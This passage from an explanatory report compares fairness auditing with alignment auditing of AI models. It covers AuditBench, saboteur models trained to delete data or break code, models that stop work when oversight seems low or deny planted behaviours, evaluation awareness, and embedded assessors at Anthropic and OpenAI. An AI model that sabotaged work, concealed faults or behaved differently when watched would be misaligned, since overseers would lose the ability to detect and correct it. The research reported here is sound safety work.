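| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Adjust the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools need only black-box access, but their lead comes mostly from models trained on documents. The best one succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts with the two document-trained versions. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the versions trained on conversations. This tool probably suits the document-trained models unusually well because continuing plain text resembles reading documents.

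The effect of tools that use the model's internals also depended on how the model was trained. In document-trained models given the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest of the four versions, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

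The scoring was generous in that the agent could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It also knew that every model had a planted behaviour. The results therefore measure how well it can name a fault that exists, but not whether it can tell a faulty model from a sound one.

### Evidence that the auditor does not use

An auditor can miss a fault even when a tool reveals evidence of it. When a model had learned to fake solutions to programming problems, a sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. *AuditBench* calls this the "tool-to-agent gap". The participants in the bird-and-dog study had a similar difficulty. They saw that the maps highlighted the wrong things but still hesitated to reject the model.

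Tools can also mislead. Adjusting a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agents wasted time on these. Agents underused other tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could make the model continue plain text, they never tried it.

But some tools made particular faults much easier to find. One planted behaviour was opposition to AI regulation. On one version of the model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with sparse autoencoder features, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language.

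Another behaviour looks much like discrimination. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When a tool made the model write users' messages, the model wrote some from users who said they worked there. The agent then ran what was in effect a paired test, comparing how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on the other. A fairness auditor would have needed to know in advance to test for the user's employer, but here the tool supplied that attribute.

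### Telling faulty models from sound ones

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. They then ran a lighter form of the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs.

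The researcher classified all five correctly. The agent's own reports and average scores flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intent, but lost it when summarising thousands of transcripts. The researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

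This was one game with one human auditor, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing. The task was harder than usual because the benign models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5. Compared with that model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone.

Matched controls provide another check on false alarms. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five faulty models with one trained on the same user prompts but with good answers. A method that also flags the control has probably detected the training rather than the fault. One of the faulty models stops after finishing 25% to 60% of a list of tasks, but only when the prompt suggests little oversight.

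### Planted bias in medical advice

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) combined the two fields by planting demographic biases and using an alignment-style agent to look for them. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. They also trained each model to give the ordinary answer when the case did not mention the relevant attribute, so that the bias would depend on that attribute.

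The agent saw ten answers that showed the bias and could then question the model for up to 15 turns. Another model scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. Across 163 biased models, the agent did best on race, then gender, then age. Interpretability tools helped with race, but adjusting the model towards honesty lowered the score for age by 0.21.

The agent did much better when the model's chain of thought mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). The researchers had trained the models only to choose an answer, not to explain it, so they had not planted this reasoning. Biases that appear in the reasoning are easier to find, but those that Arcuschin and colleagues listed rarely appeared there.

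### What counted as finding the fault

These studies set their auditors different tasks, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

| Test | Planted fault | What the auditor knew | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Backgrounds that give away the answer | Nothing about the fault | Declining to recommend the model |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Tag, stripes or blur | Possible signals, for one group only | Declining to recommend the model |
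| Anthropic's 2025 game | Exploiting reward models | Not the objective | Naming the objective |
| *AuditBench* | One of 14 behaviours | That the model had a hidden behaviour | One correct guess in ten |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Sabotage | That each model was a saboteur or benign | Classifying each model |
| Wang and colleagues | Bias by gender, age or race | Ten biased answers | A description close to the truth |

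A participant in the explanation studies could reject a model without knowing what was wrong with it, while an *AuditBench* agent had to name the fault but could be wrong nine times. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses a stricter standard for models with a hidden preference. Its auditors know they are looking for a preference, but succeed only if their final report names the exact one, such as owls or Fanta. Even when the standard stays the same, results can depend on what the auditor is given. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found this when it gave Petri different resources, such as the code that a model was working on.

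The difference in what auditors know beforehand matters most for comparing the fields. Fairness auditors usually know which attributes to test and need to find out whether the model uses them. Alignment auditors often have to work out what the fault might be before they can test for it. The explanation studies and *AuditBench* both suggest that this is the harder part.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

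Critics object that a method may find planted faults only because of how they were planted. Researchers usually add them after the main training, by training the model further on a small set of examples about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this leaves obvious marks. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the altered model and the original, then added an amplified version of it to the model's activations as it generated text. The resulting text often revealed the planted behaviour. A fault that arose during the main training may leave no such mark, and there may be no earlier version of the model without the fault to compare against.

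Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion parameters each, using up to seven methods. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used, since a stronger quirk would be easier to find. In their most realistic method, they changed some of the data from one stage of an open model's original training to include the quirk, then repeated that stage.

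The quirks planted this way were often harder to detect with interpretability tools than those added afterwards. They were much harder still to detect when the researchers trained a clean model on the answers of a model with the quirk. No training method consistently produced the most detectable quirks across the different behaviours, tools and models. The models were small and the quirks harmless, but the results are good reason to doubt any success rate measured on faults planted in only one way.

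Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers trained the *AuditBench* models to deny their behaviours, whereas nobody trained the hiring models to conceal a preference for some applicants. Before the concealment training, *AuditBench* models that had learned their behaviours from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those that had learned them from conversations confessed on about 9%. After the stronger version of the training, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

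Crude training can make a fault harder to find by damaging the model. Wang and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on only "yes" or "no" answers to decide whether to buy a car. In the example they show, the model gave no reason when an auditor asked for one. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, and the results of one interpretability tool improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

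In their medical models, the relationship depended on the type of bias. An interpretability tool found more of the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their ability to chat (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they are evidence against using a simple correction to convert a success rate on planted faults into one for natural faults.

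One way to make planted faults more realistic is to undo part of the training. Wang and colleagues average the weights of the biased model with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × biased weights

The model keeps all of the new training at q = 1 and none at q = 0. In one model with an age bias, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved back towards the original model's levels. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak for the test. *AuditBench* instead varies the training, on the grounds that nobody knows which version best resembles a future model's natural faults.

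Auditing agents have also found faults that nobody planted. One of Anthropic's agents discovered behaviours that the company then described in its report on Claude 4. This shows the method works outside tests with planted faults. Nobody knows how many natural faults it misses, because there is no complete list of them.

Fairness research has measured some faults that nobody planted, and these could also be used to test auditors. Karvonen and Marks, for example, measured racial gaps in commercial models' interview decisions. An auditing agent could be given one of these models, without being told about race or hiring, to see whether it finds the gap. The agent's success rate would cover only faults that a paired test can measure, but it would not depend on how a researcher chose to plant a fault.

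## Audits from outside, by law and by invitation

The value of an audit depends partly on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, who may publish the findings, and what follows from a bad result. Researchers sometimes test a system without its owner's permission, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with commercial face software in *Gender Shades* (2018). Some laws require audits, such as New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI invited outside evaluators to work inside the companies.

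| Question | Without permission: *Gender Shades* | By law: Local Law 144 | By invitation: Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The auditors choose themselves | The employer or the software's vendor | The AI company |
| What may the auditor see? | Outputs for the auditor's own inputs | Records of decisions, with applicants' sex and race | Some unreleased models, training records and internal documents |
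| Who may publish? | The auditors | The employer must publish a summary | The auditors, after the company removes confidential material |
| What follows from a bad result? | Publicity | Publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit under other laws | Publicity, and in one case a report to a board committee |

The health-care audit was a mixture, since the researchers used a hospital's internal records without the manufacturer's involvement.

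### Testing face software without permission

Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Each product labelled photographs of faces as male or female. Existing test sets showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers made a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They graded each person's skin on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and counted errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

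They sent the companies the results before publishing them. All three released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini tested these on the same photographs in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for the groups with the most and the fewest errors.

| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
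|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's errors in this group fell from about 56 to about 4. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been publicly named, did much worse in 2018 than the three companies that had. This is decent evidence that publicity helped, but there are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too.

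The systems may also have improved more on these photographs than elsewhere, because a company can tune a system to an audit that it knows about. Results can also vary greatly depending on who runs the test. IBM had tested its new version on similar photographs and announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found a rate almost five times as high.

Amazon objected that labelling a face male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is, which is what police wanted its software for. The objection was partly fair, since *Gender Shades* measured only the first task. But in 2019 the American standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many wrongly matched Black and Asian faces more often than White ones.

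Auditors who work without permission take some legal risk. Websites' terms of use often forbid false accounts and automated queries, and a paired test may need both. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C., considered the case of researchers who planned to test job sites with invented profiles. It held that breaking a site's terms in this way would not be a crime under the main American law against hacking. The site can still close the researchers' accounts.

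### A required audit with no pass mark

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer in the city may not use an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The employer or the tool's vendor hires the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call this an external audit and reserve the term "third-party" for auditors the audited organisation did not hire, such as journalists and regulators.

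The central measure is the impact ratio, which compares a group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool selects 150 of 500 men, or 30%, and 100 of 500 women, or 20%. The impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Audits under this law do not cover age or disability, so they would miss the penalty for disabled candidates that Wang, Shen and Thaler found in language models.

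Many tools give a score instead of a decision. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can hide differences among the highest scores. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if men get nearly all the highest scores and the employer interviews only the top 5%.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67, below the regulators' warning level of 0.8, may publish the result and keep using the tool. The penalties, up to $1,500 per violation, are for failing to audit, publish or notify, whatever the tool's ratio.

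The ratio alone also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If a tool treated two groups equally, a gap between 30% and 20% would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand audits with 500 applicants in each group, but in about one in four audits with 50 in each. The published summary has to include the number of applicants, so a reader can work this out.

Whether 50 applicants per group are enough depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test in which the legal presumption is the starting assumption. Suppose a tool selects 15 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. These figures are too little evidence for an auditor to overcome a presumption that the tool is fair, and also too little for its owner to overcome a presumption that it is unfair.

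### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of these employers had posted an audit that an applicant could find.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can override a person's conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, and an employer that decides its tool does not meet it does not have to post anything. An outsider cannot distinguish such an employer from one that ignores the law, so Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" instead of "non-compliance".

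Employers also have a reason not to publish. A published ratio of 0.67 could help a rejected applicant who sues under another discrimination law, and the lawsuit may cost the employer far more than the fine for not publishing.

In December 2025 the Office of the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforces the law. The responsible department relied on complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors made test calls to the city's information line to complain about a hiring tool, and three quarters of the calls never reached the right place. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one that had not complied, but the auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations.

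The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and so promised to enforce Local Law 144 more actively. At the start of 2026, the law still had the same narrow definition and set no pass mark.

Other laws do more to support audits. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit each year, and Cen and Alur put the maximum penalty for failing to comply at 6% of annual worldwide turnover. The Act also lets approved researchers obtain data from the platforms through a regulator. However, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expect traditional auditing firms to do much of the work. They warn that standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines could weaken the methods that researchers developed.

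### METR at Anthropic

No law required the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators, called embedded assessors, to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Embedded assessors examine how a company trains and uses its models, as well as the finished product.

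Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for wanting this. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks could arise then. Many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Evaluation awareness can make a test of the finished model misleading. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents arose during development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

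Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

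Until then, Anthropic had kept the right to block a review or cut any part of it. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those terms, and saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic made no cuts, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The new terms allowed METR to see much more, but readers of its first report saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information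 and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Those rights let METR disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

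### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on the assessors' own announcements.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records |
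| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited chains of thought and selected internal tests |
| Goodfire | The models' internal workings during training | Its own interpretability platform, used inside OpenAI |

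These terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI must also approve each team member. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the workspace. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

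All three assessors that report mainly to the public expect some limits on publication. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's protocols also let it ask assessors to wait for a period before publishing. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

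Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, the evaluators would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. They may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

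Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the most restrictive term bars it from publishing the results. This weakens the case for embedding for the public, because the risks of internal use were one of the main reasons for letting evaluators in. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the unedited findings. In 2024, OpenAI gave this committee the power to delay a release, so it could act on a result that the public never sees, although the terms that Transluce describes don't require it to.

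### Which access supports which claim

The three arrangements give auditors very different views of a system, and researchers disagree about how much an auditor needs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue, as their title puts it, that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Their case has several parts:

- An auditor who can only send inputs has to guess which ones will cause a failure. One who can see the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input would make a bad output more likely, and search much faster.
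- A commercial product often combines a model with filters. If it refuses a dangerous request, a black-box auditor cannot tell whether the model or the filter refused, and so whether the danger would return without the filter.
- A model may have abilities that it does not normally display. An auditor with white-box access can train it briefly on a task to see whether they emerge.
- Black-box tests give developers little help in repairing a fault, because they do not locate its cause.

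Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. To protect trade secrets, they suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. Embedded assessment resembles the on-site arrangement.

Cen and Alur instead ask for black-box access as a minimum. They argue that it provides the most conclusive evidence, because an output certainly came from the system, while other evidence requires auditors to infer what the system will do. For example, a model trained on skewed data may not discriminate, and the health-care algorithm was unfair even though race was not among its inputs. Black-box tests also keep a company's code private, and auditors can reuse them when the company changes its methods.

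The two papers conflict less than this suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They think auditors often do not need full access, partly because a procedure meant for many systems cannot be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with examining a single advanced system thoroughly. The right amount of access therefore depends on the claim being tested, and the table applies that principle to the three arrangements.

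| Claim | Access that can test it |
|---|---|
| A product mislabels darker-skinned women more often than other people | Queries, and photographs with known labels |
| A hiring tool selects women less often than men | Records of its decisions and of applicants' sex |
| A change of name changes the tool's decision | Queries |
| Training did not reward a model for working against its developers | Training data, rewards and versions saved during training |
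| No model has worked against its developers in internal use | Complete logs of internal use |

Black-box access was enough for *Gender Shades* because its claim was about error rates. The paper did not establish why the errors occurred, but the companies had reason to investigate that and could do so themselves. Casper and colleagues' fourth objection matters less when the owner of a system is willing to fix it.

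Local Law 144 does not guarantee auditors even black-box access, which Cen and Alur consider the minimum, because auditors can calculate impact ratios from records without ever sending the tool an input. Those records cannot replace a paired test, for which auditors would need only permission to send the tool invented applications.

The last two claims in the table are the important ones for the embedded assessors, and they can't be settled by querying a finished model, however many times. Apollo Research is testing versions of both at OpenAI. The claim about internal use is especially hard to verify, because a single missing set of logs could contain the exception.

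Experiments on access only partly support Casper and colleagues. Access to activations helped Goyal and colleagues detect lies but hardly helped them measure a gap between groups, and the best tools in *AuditBench* needed only black-box access. Casper and colleagues' argument for access to records and documentation seems stronger than their argument for access to weights, because the health-care audit and METR's assessment of Anthropic both depended on data that outsiders normally cannot see.

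### Evidence that readers cannot see

Greater access for the auditor can leave the public with less to check. Anyone with the photographs and an account could have repeated *Gender Shades*. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat METR's assessment, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, so its independence matters more than Buolamwini and Gebru's did. (Gebru in fact worked at Microsoft, one of the companies they tested.)

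Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants, and METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit. METR also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have given it access and computing credits.

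The objection about authority is hard to answer, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic has tried to address the objection about closeness by requiring evaluators to hold no equity in the company. Social ties are harder to rule out in such a small field, but they have not stopped METR from publishing conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid.

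A critical review can also have some effect without formal authority. In May 2026, METR published its original and updated reviews of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and expected the company to revise the public version as the updated review anticipated. But changing a report is much easier than delaying a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if the findings don't influence development decisions.

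Evaluators also need precise claims to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies do not usually make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their models may do well on them only because they were trained to.

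Apollo Research proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to test, and its pilot at OpenAI follows this plan. One claim is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. Even with every training record available, the evaluators will have to decide how many doubtful examples are enough to reject the claim.

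## COMPAS and the dispute over what counts as a good result

An auditor with full access to a system still needs a standard to judge it by, and applying two reasonable standards to the same data can lead to opposite conclusions. The best-known example concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software that scores criminal defendants in the United States by how likely they are to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, largely agreed with ProPublica about the numbers but replied that the scores predicted reoffending equally well for Black and White defendants.

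### Two readings of the same scores

Most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answered a COMPAS questionnaire when booked into jail and received a score from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked whether each person had a new arrest within two years. They treated scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and scores of 5 to 10 as higher risk. The table gives the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants.

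| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk label, among people with no new arrest (false-positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among people with a new arrest (false-negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a higher-risk label (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

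ProPublica emphasized that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have had a higher-risk label, while White defendants who did reoffend were more likely to have had a low-risk one. Northpointe pointed to the label's predictive value, since defendants labeled higher-risk had roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever their race. The gap between the two groups, 63% against 59%, is small enough that chance alone would produce one as large about one time in twenty.

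ProPublica answered that Northpointe viewed the test as its customers, mainly judges, would. The test looks very different to defendants, especially those wrongly classed as future criminals.

Correcting a flaw in ProPublica's data does not settle the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake with the two-year cutoff had left too many reoffenders in the data. The correction lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values, but it barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates. The false-positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, and the false-negative rate only among people who did, so the proportion of reoffenders in the data has little effect on either.

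Some critics also thought ProPublica should have counted only scores above 7 as high risk. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found large gaps in error rates at that cutoff too, and proved that some gap was unavoidable.

### Why the two standards conflict

The proof uses four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffend.
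- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label.

Take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and pN(1 − FNR) of the reoffenders correctly receive a higher-risk label. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If PPV is 0.6, for example, there are 0.4/0.6 wrong labels for each correct one, or two for every three. Multiplying gives the number of wrong higher-risk labels, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

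FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, everything on the right is equal except the base rate, so their false-positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 30%, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both groups:

higher base rate: (0.5/0.5) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.65 = 0.43

lower base rate: (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.65 = 0.19

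People labeled higher-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool gives that label to the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet it also gives the label to 43% of the people who don't reoffend in one group, compared with 19% in the other.

A developer could lower the 43% false positive rate to 19% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss more reoffenders. By the formula, 1 − FNR would have to fall to 0.186/0.667, or 0.28, in the group with the higher base rate. The tool would miss 72% of reoffenders in that group and 35% in the other.

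Differences in base rates explain part of the gap in Broward County. By the same formula, if White defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants and their PPV and FNR had not changed, their false-positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders, which tends to happen when a single cutoff is used and one group's scores are higher overall.

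Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, concerns one cutoff. Obermeyer and colleagues applied a different standard, calibration, to the health-care algorithm. For COMPAS, calibration requires that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend in both groups, whatever the score, and COMPAS roughly meets it. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that calibration conflicts with a version of equal error rates that needs no cutoff. They defined calibration to mean that, within each group, the predicted risks are accurate, so that 30% of the people given a risk of 30% reoffend, for example. Their version of equal error rates requires that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too.

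The conflict comes down to simple averages. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. Then:

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

Rearranging this gives:

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If both groups have the same x and the same y, the left side is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is a tool that predicts perfectly, for which y is 1, x is 0 and the fraction is undefined. The three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to judges who estimate risk themselves.

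### Choosing between them

Neither proof shows which standard is better. A good practical argument for calibration is that without it, a score of 7 could mean different things for Black and White defendants, and a judge who knew this would have reason to read the score differently according to race. The argument for equal error rates is that two people who behave the same way afterwards should not have been treated differently because of their group.

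How much the errors matter depends on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova works this out for a simple sentencing rule, in which a higher-risk label adds a fixed amount to the sentence. If it adds ten months, then among people who would not have reoffended, the average Black defendant in Broward County would serve longer than the average White one by:

10 × (0.449 − 0.235) = 2.1 months

But some tools, like the health-care algorithm, direct help to the people with the highest scores. In these cases, a false positive gives someone help they don't need, while the more serious error is a false negative, which denies help to someone who does.

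Statistical parity requires a tool to select the same share of each group, and the impact ratio in New York's hiring law measures how far a tool departs from that standard. Chouldechova thinks statistical parity can make sense for hiring and university admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute also measured reoffending by new arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating how often Black defendants offend. The false-positive rates have the same weakness, since some people with no new arrest will have committed undetected crimes.

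### What alignment auditors count as success

All the standards above compare groups, so a model that deceived every user equally often could satisfy all of them. Alignment auditors compare a model's behaviour with what its developers intended, so they count unintended deception as a failure whoever the user is.

This makes rare behaviour much more important. A sample of 2,500 people is enough to estimate a false-positive rate of 45% to within about 2 percentage points. But suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses. The chance of seeing it at least once in 2,500 trials is:

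1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,500 = 0.22

An auditor would therefore usually find nothing, and would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous behavior even once. If people then used the model a million times, the behavior would occur about 100 times. A hundred extra mistakes among a million defendants would hardly change a false-positive rate, but one of a hundred attempts to switch off a monitoring system might succeed.

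Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the trials as a random sample of real use. A model may detect that it is being tested, or misbehave only in response to particular prompts. Auditors therefore also search for failures. A search can find a fault that sampling would miss, but it does not show how often the fault would occur in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines several methods for this reason. The company runs fixed evaluations for risks it knows about, monitors models during training and internal use, simulates deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. It discusses the limits of each method, including whether results on fixed evaluations carry over to real use.

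Alignment auditors also want to know why a model behaves as it does, for instance whether it is trying to help its user or to satisfy its grader, while fairness auditors can more often ignore the cause.

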